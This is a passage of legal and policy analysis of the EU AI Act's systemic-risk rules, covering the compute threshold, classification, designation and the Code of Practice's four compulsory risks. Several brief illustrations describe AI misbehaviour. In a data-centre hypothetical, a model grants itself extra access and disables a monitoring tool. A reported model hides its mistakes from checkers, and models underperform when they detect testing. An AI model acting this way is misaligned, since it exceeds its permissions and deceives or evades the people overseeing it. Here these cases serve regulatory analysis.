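These cases do not bind EU courts, but their reasoning suits Article 55. A workable standard is to treat a harm as foreseeable if its type can be identified and there is a plausible account of how the model's capabilities could lead to it, in enough detail to test. If a provider had to foresee the exact path to a harm, the duty would hardly ever apply to new technology, and if "AI might hurt people" were enough, every harm would be foreseeable. The provider then works out the specific paths itself, because Measure 2.2 of the Code requires it to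 write scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified.

Some harms will be of a type that nobody expected. These are not "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider that searched properly and missed one has not failed in its duty to assess. The *General FAQ* warns that the most advanced models may pose "novel risks", but a new risk can still be foreseeable. Engineers listed many of the dangers of the first crewed flight to the Moon in advance. The exclusion also ends once an unforeseen harm happens, because the harm is then an "actual" effect and falls under the definition.

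### Three test cases

Suppose a criminal uses a model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and shuts down several hospitals. This is the easiest case because Recital 110 mentions the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and criminals predictably misuse capable tools. The harm is plainly foreseeable on the broader reading. It would be unforeseeable if the law required the provider to foresee the exact path, since the provider could not have named the hospitals or the flaw. The provider would do better to argue that the harm was not "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, for instance if the attacker had needed only a convincing email that a much weaker model could have written.

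A model asked to speed up a company's data centre might exceed its instructions by giving itself extra access rights and switching off a monitoring tool that slows the centre down. Recital 110 covers problems of control and lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence risk, so a competent expert could foresee unauthorised actions of this kind.

It is less clear that foreseeing them means foreseeing a catastrophe, such as a model that its operators can no longer shut down. One can see the catastrophe as the same type of harm on a larger scale, as in *Hughes*, or as a different type, as in *Doughty*. The recital mentions self-copying models and interference with critical infrastructure, so a provider can hardly leave such a catastrophe off its list of candidate risks. How much weight to give it depends on evidence, including the provider's own tests.

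The slow erosion of human expertise is the hardest of the three. For example, junior doctors might let a model that is usually right make most diagnoses. After ten years, few doctors would be able to tell when it was wrong or manage without it during an outage. Recital 110 does not describe this kind of harm. Incident reports might never reveal it because it involves no attacker or single accident, and each provider contributes only part of it.

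The type of harm is still foreseeable, because people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it, but there is no good estimate of how much skill they would lose or how much damage would follow. If "reasonably foreseeable" meant "likely", a provider could probably ignore this harm. If "possible" risks include candidates, the provider should at least examine it. The Code's instruction to extrapolate from adoption rates is useful here, since the harm depends on how many doctors rely on the model and for how long. The model's reach could then establish the required impact on the EU market. The provider could still object that heavy use of any decent software causes this harm, so it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. That objection seems stronger for spell-checking than for medical diagnosis.

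### How publication makes a risk foreseeable

If foreseeability depends on what a competent expert could know, one organisation's discovery can make a harm foreseeable for all the others. By that standard, Molina and Rowland's paper made ozone depletion foreseeable for every maker of CFCs, including those that had never studied the atmosphere.

Measure 2.1 of the Code builds this effect into the first step of risk identification. Signatories must take into account information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They must also consider information published or given to them directly by the AI Office, the scientific panel, or other expert bodies that the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

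Suppose one company reports in March that its new model hid mistakes from the people checking its work. A competitor that plans to release a similar model in May can no longer treat this behaviour as unforeseeable. It must test whether its own model does the same, though it may well find that it does not. A third company, whose model is already on the market, must reassess that model as part of its continuing duty. A company that has not signed the Code is not bound by Measure 2.1, but it would have trouble persuading the Commission that a competent expert would have overlooked a prominent competitor's report.

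Under Article 55, a published warning should also count only if it gives other experts something to check, such as a result they can try to repeat. Tesauro thought that even one isolated scientific opinion could deprive a manufacturer of its defence, but that seems to give too much weight to unsupported speculation here. If later experiments refute the warning, providers can reasonably remove the risk from their lists.

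Findings that stay secret do not have this effect. CSET points out that signatories need to publish summaries of their model reports only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office receives the fuller reports in confidence, so it may know of a danger that one provider has found and the others cannot reasonably foresee until the Office warns them.

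## Which models are covered, and does coverage presume that they are dangerous?

A provider has to search for systemic risks only if its model is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Classification is therefore the first step that needs evidence, and the legislators made it the easiest one. For most models it depends on a single number, and nobody has to show that the model could hurt anyone.

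### Two routes into the top group

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the text as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Because people could argue for a long time about which tests matter, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. In 2024 the European Commission put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros.

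Under the second route, the Commission designates a model by its own decision because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models covered by the first route.

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still match the capabilities of the best models. Its provider then has the same duties, but the presumption doesn't apply, so someone has to show that the model is that capable.

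### Counting the calculations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For many large language models, a simple approximation is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the parameters.

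Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the threshold. The training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. Anyone can do this calculation because Meta published both figures. Many of its competitors no longer publish theirs.

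Training involves more than one pass through text, so the European Commission also had to decide which compute counts. Providers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It does not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a larger model that the new one is trained to imitate.

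An estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, could therefore have used slightly more than 10²⁵. It doesn't have to notify the Commission based on that estimate, but it must keep tracking its compute use as training continues.

The guidelines set a separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model to ignore its safety rules takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

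### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start, so it may receive the notice before the model exists.

The provider may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The guidelines distinguish two ways to argue this.

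The more promising way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because it will not match the most advanced models. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. Forecasts can come from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller versions of the model. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with middling benchmark results has a much better case than one at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

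The evidence must meet the standard of "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission borrowed this phrase from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. That law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has enough users. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways despite having enough users. It rejected similar arguments from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which challenged the decision in the EU's General Court and lost in 2024.

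A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This argument seems very unlikely to succeed, and the guidelines give no example of one that would. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds, whether already taken or only planned, because someone still has to check that they keep working. It could also treat the removal of all dangerous biology from the training data as a safety measure.

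If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. Meanwhile, the duties apply in full. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII, of which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy, has the text:

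- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
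- the number of registered end-users.

None of the seven criteria concerns whether the model has harmed anyone. An incident could still matter indirectly, for example by showing that a model is more autonomous than its test scores suggested.

The annex does not weight the criteria and sets a minimum only for reach, through a presumption, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. It could perhaps designate a widely used model of ordinary ability, since Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact". The provider would have a good counterargument, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities.

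The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It cannot simply repeat its objections, which belong in the EU courts. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

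The European Commission can also designate a model if its provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider.

### What exactly does the law presume?

The Act presumes from a model's training compute that it is about as capable as the best models, and it requires providers of such capable models to look for systemic risks and reduce them. Only the presumption is an estimate about the particular model, and the provider can dispute it with test results. The duty to look for and reduce risks rests on a judgement the legislators made in advance about the whole class of models, so a provider can't avoid it by showing that its model has caused no harm.

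Article 51(2) presumes only that a model with high compute has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, in the version on Mishcon de Reya's website, is broader and describes high compute as leading to a presumption that the model is one "with systemic risks". The Commission's *General FAQ* follows the narrower wording of Article 51(2).

In one sense, coverage does presume that a model is dangerous, because the official label is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and the provider has to argue that it shouldn't apply. But the label mostly leads to an investigation. Similarly, lorry drivers need a special licence because of the damage a lorry can do in a collision, which doesn't imply that any particular lorry will hit someone.

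EU judges accepted reasoning about a whole class when they upheld the ban on the feed antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The AI Act needed less support than that ban because it requires companies to study a product, whereas the ban took products off the market.

The difference in cost affects how likely danger must be before acting is worthwhile. Under the rule for setting thresholds, the probability must exceed C / (C + L). Suppose a dangerous model would cause €1 billion of damage, and a full assessment costing €5 million would prevent it. Assessing the model is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. If the only option were a ban that cost society €1 billion in lost benefits, the probability would have to exceed 50%. The 0.5% threshold is too low if the tests would miss the danger, but even if they often did, the threshold for an assessment would remain well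 below the threshold for a ban.

Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive depends on the route:

| Question | Who must supply the evidence | If it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model above 10²⁵ FLOP lack high-impact capabilities? | The provider | The duties apply |
| Should the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP? | The Commission | The duties probably do not apply |
| Should a designation end? | The provider, with new reasons | The duties continue |

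Above the threshold, the provider bears the full burden of proof, because doubt counts against it. This resembles the strongest version of the precautionary principle, but the consequences are milder, because a provider that fails to rebut the presumption may still sell its model if it carries out the four duties.

### Does compute track capability?

The case for using compute is as much about convenience as accuracy. The AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that it was the best single measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Larger training runs had tended to produce more capable models. A company can calculate its compute before training, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can partly check the figure against the number of chips the company has. The threshold also excludes small firms, because they can't afford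 to reach it. Heim and Koessler meant compute as a first filter, and thought regulators should use other evidence, such as evaluations of the model, to decide which safety measures it needs.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed this kind of thinking the same year, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the approximation above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fifth as much. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

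They agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, because Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy. A regulator that stops using compute needs a better measure, and benchmarks have their own problems. Developers can train for the test, results arrive late, and a model may perform worse when it detects that it is being tested. The consequences for a model that the filter catches matter more than the choice of measure. Under the Act, all four duties apply at once, and the Commission examines the classification more closely only if the provider presents evidence. This uses compute more bluntly than Heim and Koessler proposed, although the effort required should still be proportionate to the risk.

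CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objects that using a single measure to set the threshold for general-purpose models departs from technological neutrality, the idea that a law should not depend on how engineers build a product. Lawmakers had built the Act around uses of AI, whatever the technology, and added the threshold during negotiations. The criticism is partly fair, but rules about uses would not cover the developer of a model with no particular use.

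Engineers have since found several ways of getting more capability from less training compute.

The first is reasoning at run time. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that on some mathematics problems, a small model given extra time could beat one 14 times its size, though on the hardest problems extra training helped more. The threshold counts the computation used to train a model to reason, but not the computation used when the model answers. A model can therefore become more capable when it is given longer to answer, without any increase in the computation counted toward the threshold.

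Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, creates a bigger gap in the compute count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several small models. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, solved 9.3%. The small model had probably used less than a tenth of the threshold compute. Most of its new ability came from the larger model, but the guidelines leave out the compute used to train that model. The mathematics result doesn't show that the small model rivalled GPT-4o generally, let alone that it was dangerous.

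Ordinary training also now takes less compute to reach the same performance. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Counting only the parameters used, its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Its benchmark scores were close to those of the leading American models of late 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act became law in mid-2024 would take less than 10²⁴ by the end of 2026.

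These examples weaken the unstated assumption that a model below the threshold is probably not a concern. They weaken the presumption about models above it less, because many of the most capable models still came from the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, fifty times the threshold.

### A threshold that catches more models every year

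The growth of the largest training runs causes the opposite problem. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was among the best in 2023. By 2026 it could be far behind, but the Act would still presume that it was among the most advanced.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter complained about this on the day the Commission published the Code. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers and feared that the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and set up a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption.

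Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's 2025 forecast supports the worry. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 models a year, which is much closer to what the drafters had in mind.

Current counts are unreliable. In April 2026, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions reported 12 notable models above the threshold, citing Epoch AI. Its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30, also citing Epoch AI. Twenty new models in a month is hard to believe, and Epoch AI had already counted over 30 by June 2025, so the lower figure probably reflects a narrower selection. The true number is likely well above 30, partly because many developers no longer disclose their compute.

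The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51(3) requires it to do so ("shall") when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism.

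In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, published six reports on these rules. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), they covered subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and whether a model's reach should count as a criterion. The Commission could use the reports to change the rules, but they do not commit it to doing so.

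LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from an internal note that the Commission had listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 but had put aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not promised an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, a few days before the enforcement powers began, still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

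Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations would remove many older or moderately capable models from coverage, but it would also leave small, unusually capable models further below the threshold. The Commission would then have to designate more of those small models itself, using the criteria it had just set aside. A higher threshold therefore makes sense mainly if the AI Office has enough staff to test models that no one has to report.

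The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) is only for designated models. A provider whose model is covered through the compute presumption must present any arguments against classification with its notification, and Article 52 contains no procedure for removing the model later, once newer rivals have overtaken it.

### Has anyone used these procedures?

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. As far as is publicly known, it had done neither by early December 2026. The lack of public rulings is weak evidence that no rebuttal has been decided, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but if a large model is missing from the published list, outsiders cannot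 tell whether the provider won its argument or never notified the Commission.

For now, providers largely classify themselves. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have checked the criteria already (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can fine a company that underreports its compute, but until the EU can verify these declarations, the Commission may have little chance of finding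 out.

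## Which risks does the Code of Practice require providers to consider?

Article 55 does not list the risks that providers of models with systemic risk must investigate, so providers have to decide which ones to consider. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to assess four named risks in every case and to search for any others that the model might pose.

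### The precautionary recital

In recital (g), signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", especially for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed because data are missing or poor. They are also called on in this recital to extrapolate from adoption rates and research trends.

Recital (g) uses the precautionary principle in an unusual way. Under the Commission's 2000 guidelines, officials apply the principle when deciding whether to restrict a product, after scientists have evaluated the risk. Recital (g) applies it to companies, and at a much earlier stage. It states only how the principle affects which risks a provider identifies, and doesn't call for withholding a model because of uncertainty.

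Suppose a model has 2 million users in the EU, the number doubles every six months, and each year the model gives one user in 100,000 dangerously wrong medical advice. That is 20 people a year now, but in two years it would be 320 a year among 32 million users. A provider that looked only at today's figures could dismiss a risk that belongs on its list. Similarly, if a provider's last three models came steadily closer to completing a difficult step in making a toxin, the provider should expect the next model to complete it. Such extrapolation can show that an ability or a larger audience is coming, but not that harm will follow.

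Recitals have no binding force of their own even in an EU law, and the Code isn't a law. The Commission therefore cannot fine a company merely for ignoring recital (g). The wording also differs, since signatories "recognise" what is in the recitals but "will" carry out the measures.

Recital (g) can settle an argument about what a measure means. In recital (i), signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Measure 2.1 requires them to list risks that "could stem from the model", and recital (g) makes it hard for a company to defend reading "could" as covering only what the model can do with its present users and tools. If the AI Office thought a signatory's list was too short, it could use recital (g) to argue that the signatory had not followed Measure 2.1, and then ask whether the signatory had complied with Article 55.

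Under recital (c), on proportionality, by contrast, the degree of scrutiny and the level of detail in documents should be proportionate to the risk, so a provider can cite it to limit its work on a remote danger. The two recitals are compatible if precaution mainly affects which risks a provider lists and proportionality mainly affects how much work it does on each. But a provider can't know how large a risk is, and therefore how much work is proportionate, until it has done some of that work.

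The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for a more thorough assessment when there was greater uncertainty about a model's capabilities or effects. This was in recital (c), on proportionality, but the final version of that recital leaves it out. Signatories must still allow for uncertainty later, through safety margins.

### Searching for other risks

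The open search under Measure 2.1 starts from the five types of risk in the Act's definition, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights. Appendix 1.1 repeats these types and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, child sexual abuse material, concentration of power and harm to animals ("non-human welfare").

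The provider then examines the nature of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 has three "essential characteristics", which restate the Act's conditions for a systemic risk, including that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider also considers six "contributing characteristics": whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, occurs quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage.

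Neither list mentions probability. It matters only under recital (i), where signatories resolve doubts about the appendix by considering both the probability and the severity of the harm. An improbable harm can therefore still be included at this stage if it would be severe enough.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight; 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias or a tendency to make things up; and 13 other factors, such as the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. A source is not in itself a risk, and many of the capabilities also make a model useful.

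Thousands of employers might use a model to sort job applications, and the model might slightly favour men. Discrimination is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the provider has to include it among the candidate risks. The risk grows with the model's reach, and its sources are easy to name. The provider must then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model would show the same bias, the provider can argue that the risk is not specific to those capabilities and drop it from the list.

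### The four specified risks

For the four risks in Appendix 1.4, signatories cannot make that argument:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
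- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Measure 2.1 has no exception for signatories that consider one of these risks far-fetched. A company whose engineers think loss of control is implausible must still write scenarios for it, gather information and evaluate the model. The company may then conclude that the risk is tiny and release the model.

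The Code therefore requires providers to consider these four risks even if there is no evidence that their particular model poses them. Like the compute presumption, this requirement rests on a judgement made in advance about a whole class of models. A provider can try to rebut the compute presumption, but the Code offers no procedure for showing that a specified risk is irrelevant. A provider that considers one irrelevant can only decline to sign the Code or withdraw from it.

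The definitions also affect what evidence a provider needs. The definitions of CBRN and cyber offence risks both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so the provider has to compare what people can do with and without the model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little to what they can already do. Loss of control involves no such comparison, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

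### Turning a risk into a scenario

Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios of how each risk they have identified might materialise. In a scenario for cyber offence, a gang with little technical skill could use the model to find a flaw in the software that controls a city's water pumps and write the attack code, then break in and repeat the attack in dozens of cities that use the same software.

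This makes a vague fear testable. Testers can check whether the model can find flaws of that kind, whether its attack code works, and whether beginners can use it. If the model reliably fails at a step the gang could not complete without it, the scenario is not feasible, at least for now.

A scenario is not evidence that the harm will happen, however. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous steps have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Adding detail lowers this figure, yet people often find the more detailed story more convincing, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in 1983. The 6% also leaves out the risk from other ways of attacking a water supply.

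The March 2025 draft required at least one scenario for each risk, covering the sources of the risk and the route to harm, and signatories had to consider careless and deliberate misuse. The final Measure 2.2 requires only that scenarios be "appropriate" in number and detail. Signatories now trace the routes to harm in the next stage, which the Code calls risk modelling.

### How the list changed

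The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts before the final text, and the compulsory list got shorter twice.

| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Not named in the recitals on systemic risk |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Named, with a reference to the EU treaties |
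| March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Named, with a reference to the EU treaties |
| July 2025 | The same four | Named, without the reference |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) took a cautious line without using the word "precautionary". One of its drafting principles was that measures should be stricter for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". Providers might have to mitigate a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate" that it was extremely unlikely to materialise, which would have put much of the burden of proof on them.

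The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made automated AI research part of the risk of loss of human oversight. The chairs explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves. They said they had chosen the listed risks using the Act's definition and characteristics such as speed and irreversibility. They had also asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a provider could assess it, and whether anyone had shown that parts of it could be assessed. These three questions concern how well known and how measurable a risk is, so a risk could meet all three criteria without anyone having shown that it was likely.

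The list stayed in the Code, although the AI Office had suggested in a note in the December draft that it might belong in official guidelines. The Office's reason was that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code.

The largest change came in March 2025, when the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list. They said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the Act or other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, would address them better.

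In the same draft, the entry on manipulation came close to presuming that the risk existed. As a guide, the risk was present if nobody could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that the model would enable a system to use manipulative techniques, and few providers could ever rule that out. The final definition drops this test.

The final text is softer on precaution in another way. In the December and March drafts, signatories "will take" extrapolation into account, but in the final July text they only recognise that they should. The chairs also removed the reference to Article 191 of the EU's main treaty, which probably matters little because EU judges already apply the precautionary principle well beyond environmental law. The chairs explained neither change in the statement they published with the final text.

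But the July version widened the open search. In March, signatories had to add a risk only where they could reasonably foresee that the model "will pose" it, and the other types of risk were listed for "potential consideration". Now they must list any risk that "could" stem from the model, drawing on the examples in Appendix 1.1. The chairs added public mental health, economic security and concentration of power to those examples, and expanded the sources of risk to include capabilities that could cause serious and persistent breaches of fundamental rights.

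### Should discrimination have stayed compulsory?

Civil society groups had complained about the list from the beginning. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the first draft addressed discrimination last and narrowly, and left out privacy and sexually abusive content despite clear evidence of harm. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for an explicit entry on "fundamental rights violations at scale". After the March draft moved further from what these groups wanted, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing a law legislators had already agreed on.

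CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives the fullest reply to the chairs. Much of it addresses the claim that other laws cover these harms. Most of the Act's rules on fundamental rights apply to AI systems and not to the models inside them, and many systems fall outside the high-risk categories. A chatbot that steers women away from well-paid careers might well fall outside them too. Even the maker of a high-risk system has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, which is little help if the bias is in a model that another company trained.

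The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every car built around it.

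CDT is convincing about the gaps in other laws, but less so when it argues that the Code should not tie risks strictly to new capabilities. The legal definition of systemic risk includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the drafters of a code cannot remove, so the gaps are a reason to change the law.

In its best argument, CDT accepts the definition and tries to show that discrimination meets it. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If prejudice grows with scale, more capable models may discriminate in ways that weaker ones do not. This makes it harder to dismiss discrimination as an old problem, though a provider could still reply that smaller models are prejudiced too.

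Because the definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, it tends to favour the risks people know least about. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so a harm specific to them is usually one that earlier models could not cause, and it will have little or no track record. Discrimination is well documented partly because older and weaker systems have been discriminating for years, but that history also makes it harder to call discrimination specific to the most advanced models.

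### Should the less proven risks have gone instead?

Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open AI models, made the same complaint but wanted a different remedy. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, the company objected that the list favoured remote and speculative dangers over likely ones. It called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined, and thought manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate it in the model alone.

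The company thought the list missed unintentional harm from businesses using immature AI everywhere. It cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security software update crashed millions of computers around the world. AI-written code in critical systems could cause a similar failure. The company proposed grouping risks by how they arise: careless deployment in critical settings, weak information security, and abuse on a much larger scale.

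Hugging Face also suggested that the drafters listed these risks because several large developers had already published safety policies on them and could be expected to agree. It worried that a few companies would end up choosing, defining and measuring the risks without outside scrutiny.

By March 2025, Hugging Face had made its request more specific. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it accepted that cyber offence was concrete enough to measure, but asked the chairs to move the other three risks to the optional list at least until the next review, expected in two years. It argued that without a scientific consensus on how to test for these risks, small and open developers could not prove that they had been diligent, while large companies could afford to produce results that looked relevant. The company has an obvious interest in this argument because many such developers use its platform, but the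 difficulty it describes is real.

Moving the three risks would have had a drawback that Hugging Face says little about. Good tests for a new danger tend to appear after someone is required to look for it. If providers could wait for a consensus, those with the most relevant information would have the least reason to help produce it. Two years is also a long time to leave the search optional when the harm might be irreversible. The strength of the evidence for each of the four risks today is a separate question, and models have changed a great deal since then.

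*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the draft more broadly. It described parts of the draft as overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires, and warned that such provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

The chairs also wanted the duties to stay narrow. Their statement on the final text, which is on the Future of Life Institute's website, asked the Commission to say clearly that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission did so, signatories would still have to consider discrimination and privacy in the open search, but could probably discard them more often.

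### Who signed, and who did not

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A copy from April listed 28. Eight names had since left the list and one had joined, but none of the best-known developers had left. Many signatories do not make models with systemic risk, so the four compulsory risks matter in practice to only some of them.

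Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore accepted the whole procedure for systemic risks, including the four specified ones, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. When announcing this in July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach.

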